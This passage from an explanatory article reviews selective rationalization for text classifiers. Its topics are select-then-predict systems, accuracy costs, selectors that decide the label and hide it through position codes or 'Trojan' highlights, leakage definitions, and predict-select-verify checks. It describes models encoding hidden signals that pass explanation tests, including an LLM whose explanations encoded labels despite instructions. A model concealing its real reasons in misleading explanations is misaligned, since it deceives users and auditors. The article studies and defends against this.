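According to Liu and colleagues, the guarantee means that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor but not of the whole system, because the selector processes every word. A selector for the toy review might mark the first scored word after "but", on the theory that reviewers put their main point there, or the first scored word in the review if there is no "but". In "Nice design and a sturdy base, but expensive, and the clamps are flimsy," it marks "expensive", and the predictor outputs "negative".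 The predictor never receives the word "but", yet deleting it makes the selector mark "nice" instead, which changes the label to "positive".

An unmarked word can therefore change the label only by changing which words the selector marks. This guarantee does not explain why the selector chose those words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this about FRESH, and add that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses the words either. The selector is a neural network as hard to inspect as the classifier the highlight was supposed to explain, and it may even have determined the label before marking any words.

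### The cost in accuracy

A predictor that receives a fifth of a text usually makes more mistakes than one that receives all of it. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for several systems and compared each with a classifier of equivalent architecture trained on full texts. The table shows the percentage increase in error on four of their nine datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, AG News contains news items sorted by topic, and IMDB contains whole film reviews. In MultiRC, the classifier judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true.

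| System | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 23% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 3% | 199% | 13% | 75% |
| FRESH | 90% | 50% | 15% | 0% |

These are relative increases, so a small drop in accuracy can look large when the original classifier was good. FRESH's 90% increase matches the scores that Jain and colleagues report for such sentences, where F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81, so the distance from a perfect score grew from 0.10 to 0.19. On MultiRC, they report 0.68 for the full text and 0.67 for the best version of FRESH, an increase of about 3% in that distance rather than none.

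Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the methods in the table use different architectures, so the results do not show that one method is better than another. For example, the 3% for Bastings and colleagues on SST-2 does not mean that their method would beat FRESH if both used the same networks.

Performance also depends on how much text the system keeps. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the film-review sentences average 17 words, and FRESH kept 20% of the words, or about three per sentence. The long film reviews in the same study average 728 words, and FRESH kept 30%, or more than 200 per review. The F1 score on these long reviews fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. Bastings and colleagues used a harder task with five grades of sentiment and let their system select about 40% of each sentence. It got 45.8% right, compared with 47.4% for a classifier given the full sentence.

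Jacovi and Goldberg object that people can mark the reasons for a decision without becoming worse at deciding. They attribute these systems' loss of accuracy to selectors that summarize imperfectly, and they doubt that a summary suits every task. For example, a classifier may need nearly all the words of two sentences to judge whether one contradicts the other. A developer might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for the guarantee about the predictor's input, but a patient seeking life-saving advice might not.

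### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems that select words, sentences or passages also give the classifier the rest of the text, so the label is no longer guaranteed to depend only on the selection.

Dai and Goebel's system predicts from the highlighted words alone. It replaces the vectors of unmarked words with zeros before the predictor's layers combine information across words. The system rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 for prediction, but training calculates gradients as if the values had not been rounded. To ease the chicken-and-egg problem for small networks, Dai and Goebel first train a larger select-then-predict system as a teacher. The smaller system then learns to match the teacher's selection and label probabilities as well as the correct labels. This improved the accuracy of the smaller systems on IMDB reviews with about 10% of the words marked. In one example, the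 smallest system misclassified a review because of complaints about a television version of the film, but classified it correctly after training with the teacher. A selector trained this way marks words partly because another selector marked them, so its choices are no easier to explain.

Liu and colleagues also predict from the highlight, but they question whether prediction error is a good signal for training the selector. In a review that contains "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to predict a positive label. Once the selector has marked one half, marking the other barely reduces the error, so training does little to teach the selector to find it. They propose judging a candidate highlight by the length of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from it, which tends to be long for words the network has learned to use and short for words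 it cannot use. In their experiments on four text datasets, this method found better highlights than training on prediction error. The selection still depends on the label, because the encoder learned what to respond to by predicting labels.

Their aim also differs from explaining a particular classifier. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of selection as a way to find the connection between texts and labels in a dataset, and suggest using it to clean training data. A highlight can work well for that purpose without showing a user why a particular model made a given decision.

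The label's source is less certain in the system that Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) present in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. They report that replacing a small recurrent network with BERT in the design of Lei and colleagues made the highlights worse. For the smell of beer, the overlap with human highlights (an F1 score out of 100) fell from 41.8 to 32.0. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the way BERT mixes information across positions, which makes the vectors so similar by the last layer that the selector can hardly distinguish them. They therefore use BERT's first seven layers as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor, and discard irrelevant words in stages. This raised the score for smell to 64.0.

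Yuan and colleagues train the predictor on both full texts and highlights, but state that it uses only the highlight after training. Their formula for the prediction applies the mask to the text itself, while their formula for the selector's last layers applies it to vectors that have already gone through several rounds of mixing information between words. If the predictor continues from those vectors, as the division of a single BERT between selector and predictor suggests, information from unmarked words can reach it through the vectors of marked ones. The highlight would then show which positions the predictor used, but the other words could still have influenced the prediction.

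In *MIL-BERT*, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) select passages instead of words from very long texts. They cut each text into overlapping excerpts, typically of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and process each excerpt separately. For each possible label, a selector scores all the excerpts and keeps the best one. In the version they used most, the selector and the classifier share their parameters, so the best excerpt's score for a label becomes that label's score. The system then outputs the highest-scoring label.

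If each part of the toy review were an excerpt, "Nice design and a sturdy base" would score 4 for "positive", while "but expensive" and "and the clamps are flimsy" would each score 1 for "negative". The label would be "positive", by 4 to 1. The final label comes only from the selected excerpts, but nearly all of the decision is made while selecting them and only a comparison remains, so it is hard to say that selection comes first in any interesting sense. A user can know that the system picked an excerpt because it had the highest score for that label, but the reason for the high score is still hidden in the network. Accuracy varied with the task. On a collection of politically slanted news articles, the system got 92.3% right, close to a standard BERT's 92.0%, while Longformer, a network built for long texts, reached 95.7%.

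The selector in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) marks whole sentences. It learns from labels produced by a group of teacher models, which indicate whether a sentence is evidence for any of a set of features. A separate classifier then predicts the outcome from either the marked sentences alone or those sentences together with the full report. When it receives the full report, its prediction may rest on unmarked sentences. The selector is trained to find evidence for features instead of the final outcome, so it is somewhat closer to the summarizer that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind, although the choice of features may already reflect the outcome.

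Brinner and Zarrieß use the full text to predict the label. To train their masks, they shift each word's vector towards a blank placeholder, with larger shifts for words with lower mask values. A good mask keeps enough for the model to recognise the correct label and leaves too little outside the highlight to do so. The model uses these altered texts only to learn to produce better masks, so its classifications are still based on complete texts. Brinner and Zarrieß therefore expect no loss of accuracy. However, their method cannot guarantee that words outside the highlight had no effect on the prediction, because the classifier also receives those words.

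## When the selector has already decided

A selector trained on the task's labels can predict the label first and then mark words that will make the predictor output it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this order "predict-select-predict". The first prediction is hidden because the developers present the system as one that selects first. The predictor still receives only the marked words, so checking its input does not reveal the hidden prediction.

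### One word for positive, two for negative

Zheng and colleagues show that this is possible with a system that anyone could build in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary neural classifier on full texts.
2. Write a selector that runs this classifier and marks the first word of the text if the label is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's label from the marked words.

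For the review "Nice design and a sturdy base, but expensive, and the clamps are flimsy," the toy classifier computes a sum of +2, so the selector marks "Nice". Without "sturdy", the sum is −1, and the selector marks "Nice design". The predictor can output the right label both times just by counting the marked words. As designed, it receives only those words, but they don't include "sturdy", which determined the label.

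This system can be as accurate as the classifier inside it, because that classifier makes every decision. The highlight is no easier to explain than the classifier, since the choice of words depends on the classifier's output.

Users would soon notice that the system only marks the opening words. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe a disguised version, in which the selector marks the three words that best fit the classifier's label. It measures fit by comparing each word's vector with the vectors of words on a prepared positive or negative list. A mixed film review might contain "brilliant", "moving" and "superb" as well as "dull", "tedious" and "flat", and the selector would mark whichever three matched the label. Such a highlight meets all three conditions for a rationalization of the hidden decision.

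A highlight chosen this way can hide a bad reason for the label. Suppose the toy classifier also subtracted 5 from any review that mentions a certain brand. A review of that brand with the same four scored words would get −3 and the label "negative". The selector would then mark "expensive" and "flimsy", which look like sensible reasons to complain, and a reader wouldn't learn that the brand had lowered the score.

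*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tried something similar on real film reviews. It chose words by how strongly they are associated with the label a model had already predicted, and used nothing else from that model. These highlights passed EVAL-X, a test designed to detect selections that encode the label, even when they were only ten tokens long.

A programmer who read the code of either system would find the classifier inside the selector. Zheng and colleagues hide it by training a single network to imitate the classifier and the selection rule together, so the result looks like any other neural selector. They add that a flexible enough selector could learn the same behavior in ordinary training. The construction proves that the design permits a hidden decision, but it doesn't show how often trained systems make one.

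### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for a highlight that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They describe three kinds:

- **Highlight signal.** The mask alone encodes the label, for instance by marking words near the beginning for one label and near the end for the other.
- **Arbitrary token mapping.** The marked words encode the label by a rule that means nothing to a reader, such as commas for one label and periods for the other.
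- **Default class.** The selector marks clear evidence for every label except one, and the predictor outputs the remaining label when it receives no such evidence.

The default class is the most ordinary of these. In a collection of news items, a selector could mark "striker" for sport, "shares" for business, "satellite" for science and "Tuesday" for world affairs. The predictor would be right to answer "world affairs" when it saw "Tuesday", but the word would not show a reader why the item belonged to that class.

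To find out whether trained systems leave such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate recurrent network to guess each system's own label from its mask, a row of ones and zeros without any words. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses on three datasets. One cell is empty because they could not get the training to work.

| System | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
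| Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.11 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 62.8 | 42.4 | |
| FRESH | 52.22 | 35.35 | 54.23 |

The masks therefore usually contain some information about the label, and those from Lei and colleagues' system contain a lot on IMDB. But on a dataset of medical trial reports with three labels, guesses from the same system's masks were right 33.45% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

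In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg tested for arbitrary token mappings. They counted commas, periods, dashes, capital letters and a few other features in the marked text, along with its length, and trained a small network to guess the label from these counts. The baseline used the same counts from the full text. On IMDB, accuracy was 51.22% with the full text, 57.83% with highlights from Lei and colleagues' system, and 52.46% with highlights from FRESH. Accuracy also rose for the other systems and datasets they report, mostly by small amounts.

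Neither experiment shows that a predictor uses these signals, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. The network that guessed from the masks was trained for that purpose, while the system's own predictor also receives the words and may rely on them entirely. An honest selector can also leave a pattern in the masks. If reviewers tend to put complaints at the end, a selector that marks complaints will mark later words in negative reviews. If criticism often takes two words ("not sturdy") where praise takes one ("sturdy"), the number of marked words will also differ. A mask also has one entry for each word, so it reveals the length of the text, which may correlate with the label.

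FRESH's 52.22% on SST-2 is especially weak evidence. If FRESH labelled 52% of the sentences positive, a network that always output "positive" would score 52% without using the mask. FRESH's predictor also receives a text without gaps, so it cannot determine where the marked words stood in the original.

In the master's thesis *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) tested the predictor itself. The task was to decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim, with the claim and the passage joined into one input. Nobody can do this without the claim. A BERT classifier trained on the passages alone got 56% of the test cases right, compared with 92% for one that received both the claim and the passage.

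Holvoet then trained select-then-predict systems with an extra penalty for each marked word of the claim. The best of them marked none of the claim and still got 80% right when they marked a tenth of the input, and 78% when they marked a fifth. Their predictors received only words from the passage, which alone are little help in predicting the answer. Most of the information must have come from the selector's choice of words, and to choose such helpful words, the selector must have compared the passage with the claim first.

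The penalty pushed these systems towards encoding the label, so their results show what the design can do when pushed that way. But Holvoet also trained systems without the penalty, changing the random starting numbers from run to run. These systems marked anywhere from 2% to 94% of the claim, and some that marked only 2% to 4% were still right in 75% to 77% of the test cases. This was one design on one dataset, but it is much better evidence of hidden decisions than the masks are.

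### The dominant selector

A selector can also make a hidden decision without any code, by marking a word that the predictor uses in the ordinary way. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. Their example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system labels the review negative and marks "disappointed", but the label comes from "Iran", which is more strongly associated with negative reviews in this imaginary dataset. If the reviewer had written about Hawaii, the label would have been positive.

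A selector might avoid marking "Iran" if developers trained it to imitate highlights made by people. Few people would cite a country's name as their reason for calling a review negative, so training would penalize marking it. The selector can still base its decision on "Iran" and then mark "disappointed".

This works only if the predictor treats "disappointed" as strong evidence, and the word is weak evidence on its own because people also write "not disappointed". The selector can strengthen it. In an invented example, 200 training reviews contain "disappointed", and the selector marks the word only in the 20 that also contain "Iran" and that it has already judged negative.

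| Reviews | Number | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that contain "disappointed" | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Those in which the selector marks it | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Those in which it does not | 180 | 92 | 51% |

The predictor receives "disappointed" only in the 20 reviews where the selector marks it, so it learns that the word means a 90% chance of a negative label. That is correct for those reviews, but the extra 35 percentage points come from "Iran", a word the predictor has never received.

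A developer who sees this highlight will think that the system has learned to rely too heavily on "disappointed", which is a harmless bias, and will miss the ugly one, the link between Iran and negative reviews. The obvious fix is to add positive reviews containing "disappointed" to the training data, which would leave that link untouched.

Their other example is the long book-holder review on which the toy review is based. Two imaginary systems both output "positive", but one marks only "nice" and the other marks enough to summarize the review. When a system marks only "nice" in such a mixed review, the selector has clearly decided the label, because the predictor has nothing to weigh. A user who wanted to argue that sturdiness should not have counted could not tell from that highlight whether it had.

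Jacovi and Goldberg find the longer highlight easier to understand because it leaves the predictor something to decide. But its length doesn't rule out that the selector had already chosen a label. A selector that had chosen "positive" could mark several favorable phrases and a minor complaint, and the result would look like a fair summary.

### Why training can reward a hidden decision

Training rewards correct labels and short highlights, and a selector can sometimes achieve both at a lower loss by using the position of its marks as a code for the label than by marking evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that marks only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. In the training loss used by Lei and colleagues, a single mark at either end of the text adds only 3λ₁, because the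 marking changes just once. An informative word in the middle adds 5λ₁, and an informative four-word phrase there adds 8λ₁. If the predictor gets the label right in all three cases, the code has the lowest total loss.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove a general result of this kind for systems that train the selector and predictor together. Their first lemma assumes that an input's D features (words or pixels, say) exactly determine which of K possible labels it has, that K is no larger than D, and that the penalty grows with the number of marked features. Under these conditions, the best possible solution marks at most one feature in any input.

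Each label can be assigned a different position. The selector computes the label from the full input and marks the position assigned to it. The predictor then translates the position back into the label, without using the content of the marked feature. The prediction error is zero, so a second mark would raise the penalty without reducing the error.

Jethani and colleagues extend this to labels that the input does not fully determine. A selector can then use its mask to encode its confidence in a label. In a text of a hundred words, marking word 73 could stand for a 73% probability of "positive". Longer texts have more possible masks, so the mask can encode the probability more precisely.

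They also found the effect in practice when they trained L2X, an existing method that learns its selector and predictor together, to recognise handwritten digits from one selected pixel per image. L2X got 96.0% of the digits right. The brightness of one pixel cannot separate ten digits, so the selector must have recognised the digit and passed its answer to the predictor through the pixel's position.

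Training may never reach the optimal solution that the lemma describes. The original system of Lei and colleagues mostly marked words in the right sentences of beer reviews, which a pure position code would not require. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting a rating, as that system did, gives the selector more detailed feedback than predicting one of two labels, which makes a code less likely to develop. Training the selector and predictor separately, as FRESH does, also removes the pressure to develop a code, because the selector is not adjusted to suit the predictor. But hidden decisions are still possible, as in the system with one or two marked words, where the selector is fixed before the predictor learns anything.

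A selector can also make part of the decision and leave the rest to the predictor. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain whose records include troponin, a blood value that indicates injury to the heart. Images of the heart best predict survival if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can check the troponin value, mark the appropriate images and leave troponin unmarked. A second lemma in the same paper shows that penalties on the number of marked features favor this omission. The doctor then sees which images the prediction used, but not that a blood value determined the choice.

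### Predicting the label first on purpose

To improve performance, Yu and colleagues built a system in which the selector explicitly predicts the label before it marks any words. A text contains many short clues, and a selector with no label to guide it may fail to identify the ones that matter. It may then mark misleading words, or training may produce a code shared with the predictor that fits the training texts but fails on new ones.

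Yu and colleagues suspected such a code when they trained Lei and colleagues' design on short passages about the appearance of beer, labelled only as positive or negative. One positive passage praised a "huge tan head" (the foam) and "thick lacing" (the traces it leaves on the glass), but the system marked "dark-brown/black color". Most of these passages begin with the color, so Yu and colleagues think the selector may have used some colors to stand for "positive" and others for "negative". The system labelled 76.4% of passages correctly, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text. These results fit their suspicion but do not prove it, since drinkers may like the look of dark beers.

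In the paper's own design, an ordinary classifier first predicts a label from the full text. The selector receives the text and this label and marks words, and a predictor then outputs the final label from the marked words alone. The paper states plainly that this design is predict-select-predict, and the first decision is hidden only from a user who sees the highlight and has heard that the system selects first.

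Yu and colleagues recognise that giving the selector a label makes codes more likely, because the selector only has to pass the label on. They call the result "degeneration" and try to prevent it with an adversary, a second predictor that receives only the unmarked words and learns to predict the correct label from them. If the selector marks an uninformative word as a code, the real evidence remains in the unmarked text and the adversary does well. Training therefore adds this penalty to the selector's cost:

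max(0, E_p − E_c + d),

where E_p is the predictor's error, E_c is the adversary's error and d is a margin that the developers choose. The penalty disappears once the adversary's error exceeds the predictor's by at least d. To achieve this, the selector has to take the evidence out of the unmarked text by marking it.

The passages about appearance show both the problem and the effect of the adversary. The table gives the percentage of labels predicted correctly from the marked words and from the unmarked words. A classifier given the full text got 87.1% right. For the systems trained without an adversary, Yu and colleagues later trained a separate predictor on the unmarked words.

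| System | Marked words | Unmarked words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues, with adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label first, with adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the adversary, the label-first system was almost as accurate as the classifier that received the full text. Yet its unmarked words were more informative than those left over by a random selection. The selector had left nearly all the evidence unmarked, so its marks must have worked largely as a code for the label. With the adversary, accuracy from the unmarked words fell by about 12 percentage points, and accuracy from the marked words fell by 1.7 points.

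The pattern was similar on full beer reviews. When each system marked 10% of the words, 86.14% of the words marked by Lei and colleagues' system matched human annotations, compared with 68.37% for the label-first system without the adversary and 85.67% with it. The label-first system with the adversary labelled 86.16% of reviews correctly, against 82.05% for Lei and colleagues' system.

Yu and colleagues then showed two people only the unmarked words and asked them to guess the label. They guessed correctly 58.0% of the time for the new system and 63.5% for Lei and colleagues' system, where 50% would mean that no evidence was left. So the adversary helped, but a good deal of evidence stayed outside the highlight. The adversary achieved very little on AskUbuntu, where the task was to find similar questions. The label-first system with the adversary scored 48.55 from the marked words and 48.37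 from the unmarked ones, compared with 51.55 from the full text.

Even a perfect adversary would not rule out a code. Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can mark all the evidence along with its old signal of one or two opening words, and the predictor can then use only the signal. In the toy review, the selector would mark "Nice", "sturdy", "expensive" and "flimsy" for a positive label, and the same words plus "design" for a negative one. The unmarked text contains no scored words in either case, so the adversary can only guess. The predictor ignores the four scored words and checks whether the second word of the review is marked. Marking all the evidence also makes the code harder to notice, because the highlight looks more reasonable than a single opening word.

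Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, also judge a highlight by the text that remains without it. Their method selects words whose removal most changes the probabilities of the labels. They designed it to stop selectors from marking words that merely accompany a label, such as comments on a beer's taste when the label concerns its appearance. It increased overlap with human highlights by up to 10.4% over competing methods. This overlap measures plausibility, and a selector could add a signal to these highlights in the same way.

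### Retraining the predictor

A selector's code works only if the predictor has learned it. Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, therefore trains the predictor on randomly masked inputs, so that the position of the marks carries no information during training. This would fix the "Iran" example. A predictor trained on random masks would receive "disappointed" in all sorts of reviews and learn that it indicates a negative label 55% of the time. The selector could no longer raise this to 90% by choosing when to mark the word. *Don't be fooled* (2023) recommends random masks for evaluation for the same reason, since a model retrained on each selector's output can learn the code and give that selector a high score.

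Holvoet proposes a different constraint. A classifier trained separately on full texts also receives the highlight, and training penalizes the squared difference between its label scores and the predictor's. This discourages the selector and predictor from using a private code, which the outside classifier cannot interpret. According to the thesis, the constraint makes the highlights more faithful and more plausible. But because the outside classifier learned from complete texts, it may respond erratically to fragments.

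Both remedies work against arbitrary codes and inflated words, but neither deals with the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues. When that selector has decided on "negative", it marks words like "dull" and "tedious", which do indicate a negative review. Any competent predictor will then output "negative" too, however its developers trained it. The selector still controls the outcome by choosing which side of a mixed review to pass on.

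### Selection without leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, work out what a selector would have to be like for its choices to reveal nothing. They say that a selector has label leakage if knowing that it chose these words changes the probability of a label, beyond what the words themselves indicate. Without label leakage,

P(y | marked words) = P(y | marked words, and this selector chose them).

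In the example with "Iran", the left side is 55% and the right side is 90%, so the selector leaks. Feature leakage applies the same idea to the unmarked words. It occurs if the selector's choice makes some of them more or less probable than the marked words alone would.

Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate both with two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is their sum, so an honest predictor would need both of them. This selector never marks more than one:

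| Features | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

Each row gives the predictor something different, so it can recover the label and both features every time.

They prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. So changing any unmarked word must leave the probability of that selection the same. The selector in the film review fails this condition, because changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would stop it from marking "disappointed".

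This condition rules out hidden decisions that reach the predictor through the highlight, but it also rules out some harmless selectors. For example, suppose a selector marks every occurrence of the four scored words in the toy vocabulary and does nothing else. If it marks only "nice", a predictor that has learned the rule can infer that the rest of the review does not contain "flimsy". This counts as leakage under the definition, even though the selector collects evidence for both labels and never adds up the scores to decide between them.

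Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets the condition. It starts with every feature masked. At each step, it uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop or reveal more features. It never hides a revealed feature again. When it stops, the predictor receives the revealed features. A feature that is still masked cannot have influenced the selection, because the selector never received its value.

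The drawback is that the method must choose its first feature in the same way for every input, because it has not yet seen any of the input. The middle is a sensible place to start in a picture of a digit, but a review has no position where the writer always states an opinion. A selector that had to begin with the fifth word, for example, would often pick an uninformative word such as "the". The experiments used synthetic data and images, so they do not show how well the method would work on text.

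One of these experiments tested existing methods for leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues generated all 1,024 combinations of ten binary features and made the label depend on products of pairs of features. They then estimated the highest accuracy a selector could reach without leakage for a given number of selected features. L2X, REAL-X and two other methods all exceeded this limit, which is only possible with leakage, so REAL-X's random masks had not prevented it. One of the four methods predicted every label perfectly from two features.

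Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, focus on detecting the problem. Their definition of encoding, which resembles label leakage, compares what the values of the selected inputs indicate about the label with what the choice of those inputs adds. They prove that three existing scores, including EVAL-X, can fail to rank highlights without encoding above highlights with it, and they propose STRIPE-X, which ranks them correctly. Using STRIPE-X, they found encoding in a large language model's explanations of film-review sentiment, even though the prompt had asked the model to avoid it.

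Zheng and colleagues would rather make the selector understandable. If people could follow how it chooses words, they could find a classifier hidden inside it and reject the system. If they can't, they have no more reason to accept the highlight than to accept an ordinary classifier's label. Zheng and colleagues compare a highlight to the vector that an image classifier computes just before its last layer. That vector also condenses the input, and the last layer receives nothing else. Researchers rarely accept it as an explanation, because the network that produced it is a black box.

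## Selecting words after predicting

A selector that runs before the predictor can determine the label without this being visible. Jacovi and Goldberg prevent this by running the predictor first, in a design they call predict-select-verify.

### The procedure

The system works in three steps:

1. The predictor receives the full text x and outputs the label ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector chooses a highlight h.
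3. The predictor runs again on the marked words. The highlight passes if m_p(h⊙x) = ŷ. If it fails, the selector has to choose other words.

For the review "Nice design and a sturdy base, but expensive, and the clamps are flimsy," the toy predictor computes +2 and outputs "positive". If the selector marks "expensive", the second run, on that word alone, gives −1 and "negative", so the highlight fails. If it marks "sturdy", the second run gives +3 and "positive", and the user sees that word next to the label. At least one highlight always passes, because marking every word reproduces the full text.

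The highlight cannot have caused the label, because the label existed first. A code in the highlight would not change the label the user sees, so Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that both Trojan explanations and dominant selectors are impossible in this design. The label also comes from the full text, so the system is exactly as accurate as its predictor, whereas most select-then-predict systems lose some accuracy. The check shows that the marked words are sufficient. They are evidence for an existing decision, not a summary made beforehand.

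The same highlight also cannot pass the check for both "positive" and "negative", because the predictor outputs only one label for any given set of marked words.

This guarantee is narrow, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the highlight includes all the evidence the predictor used.

### Post-hoc highlights without a check

Many tools keep the words with the highest importance scores but never run the predictor on those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg say that readers can take such a highlight as evidence for the label but have no assurance that it is sufficient.

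The highlight may even support the opposite label. Suppose a review contains "sturdy" once and "expensive" and "flimsy" twice each. The toy classifier computes 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and outputs "negative". A program that marks only the word with the largest score, ignoring the sign, will mark "sturdy". Running the predictor on "sturdy" alone would have exposed the mistake, because the output is "positive".

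Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, found that real highlights often fail in this way. They trained a neural network to predict reviewers' ratings of beer aroma, then searched for small sets of words that kept its prediction above a threshold. For comparison, they selected the same number of words using two common scoring methods, LIME and integrated gradients. LIME fits a weighted sum to a classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a blank text gradually turns into the real one. The words these methods scored highest often left the prediction far below the threshold. When the researchers added more words until the prediction reached the threshold, the highlights became much longer and included many unimportant words.

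Testing highlights on the predictor can work better than choosing words by their importance scores, even if the highlights are chosen at random. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared LIME with a program that tries random masks and keeps the one that best preserves the model's confidence. Both had the same computing budget, typically 1,000 runs of the model. The random search preserved confidence better in nine of ten comparisons, partly because it selects directly for the quantity being measured, but so does any selector that has to pass a sufficiency check.

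Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search more systematically. Their method explains a classifier that developers have already trained, unlike their other system, which learns to produce masks along with its labels. Each word gets a mask value λ between 0 and 1. The program uses it to blend the word's vector with the vector b of a padding token, a filler that BERT learns to treat as uninformative:

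x̃ = λ·x + (1 − λ)·b.

A value of 1 leaves the word as it is, and a value of 0 replaces it with filler. A second altered text, x̃ᶜ, does the opposite and keeps whatever the first one masks. The program adjusts the mask values step by step to minimize

−L(x̃, c) + L(x̃ᶜ, c) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ,

where L measures how strongly the model favors the label c. The first term rewards a highlight that is enough for the label, and the second penalizes evidence left outside it. Ω_λ keeps the highlight short, and Ω_σ favors similar values for neighboring words, so that the result consists of phrases.

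The second term makes this objective stricter than a sufficiency check. If only "nice" is highlighted in the toy review, the remaining words still have a positive sum, +1, so the term penalizes this highlight. Highlighting "sturdy" instead leaves −1, and highlighting both words leaves −2. The objective therefore favors highlighting "sturdy", and may favor highlighting "nice" too if the penalty on length is small.

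On film reviews, the method matched passages marked by people better than the other methods that Brinner and Zarrieß tested. Its score for matching whole passages was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.125 for the next best, so most passages still did not match. The score fell to 0.091 without Ω_σ, the developers' built-in preference for phrases. Much of the resemblance to human highlights therefore comes from that preference and is little evidence of how the classifier works. The method is also slow, taking two to three minutes for some texts with BERT.

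To turn the optimized mask values into a highlight, a separate statistical model estimates what percentage of the words to show, and the program keeps the words with the highest values. The optimization favors a sufficient highlight, but no step checks whether the words shown are sufficient. A developer could add that check with one more run of the classifier.

### What a passing highlight leaves open

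In the toy review, two single words pass the check, but only one of them decided the label:

| Word | Sum for the word alone | Passes? | Sum without the word | Label without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | +1 | yes | +1 | positive |
| sturdy | +3 | yes | −1 | negative |
| expensive | −1 | no | +3 | positive |
| flimsy | −1 | no | +3 | positive |

The check shows what effect a word can have on its own, which may differ from its effect in the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they say that "nice" is probably not useful evidence for the real book-holder review, even in a predict-select-verify system, because it is too trivial.

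This gap could hide a bad reason for a label. Jacovi and Goldberg do not discuss the possibility, but it follows from the procedure. In their film review, "Iran" is the real reason for a negative label and "disappointed" is the respectable one. If the classifier adds up word scores, with +2 for "interesting", −1 for "disappointed" and −3 for "Iran", the sum is −2 and the label is negative. Without "Iran", the sum would be +1 and the label would be positive. A selector trained to imitate human highlights marks "disappointed", and the highlight passes because the predictor computes −1 from that word, which also gives a negative label.

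The selector did not influence the decision, so Jacovi and Goldberg are right that it was not dominant. But a developer who sees the highlight may still attribute the decision to "disappointed" and overlook "Iran", just as in the select-then-predict version.

The check is weaker still for a label that the predictor outputs by default. The toy classifier labels a text negative if the sum is 0, so a text without any scored words is negative. The review "Nice clamps, but expensive" is also negative, since its sum is 1 − 1 = 0. The highlight "clamps" gives 0 too, so it passes the check, although the word has nothing to do with the label. Carter and colleagues avoid this by producing no highlight when the model would reach the same decision for an average, uninformative input. They argue that it is then hard to say which part of the text is responsible.

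### Contrastive highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg address trivial evidence by asking why a classifier chose one label rather than another, called the foil. Research on human explanations suggests that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and the foil, Q, is an alternative. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, saying that Elmo drank water because he was thirsty explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea.

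The user chooses a foil ĉ and marks some words h that they believe support it. The predictor then runs on those words. If it does not output the foil, the user learns that the words are not enough for that label. If it does output the foil, a program looks for the smallest addition that brings back the original label c:

h_c = argmin |h + h_Δ|, subject to |h_Δ| > 0 and m_p((h + h_Δ)⊙x) = c.

Here h_Δ stands for the added words and |h + h_Δ| for the total number of marked words.

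Suppose a buyer thinks the toy review should be negative and marks "expensive". The predictor computes −1 and outputs "negative", so it treats the word as evidence for the foil. The program then tries adding each of the other scored words:

| Added word | Sum with "expensive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| nice | 0 | negative |
| sturdy | +2 | positive |
| flimsy | −2 | negative |

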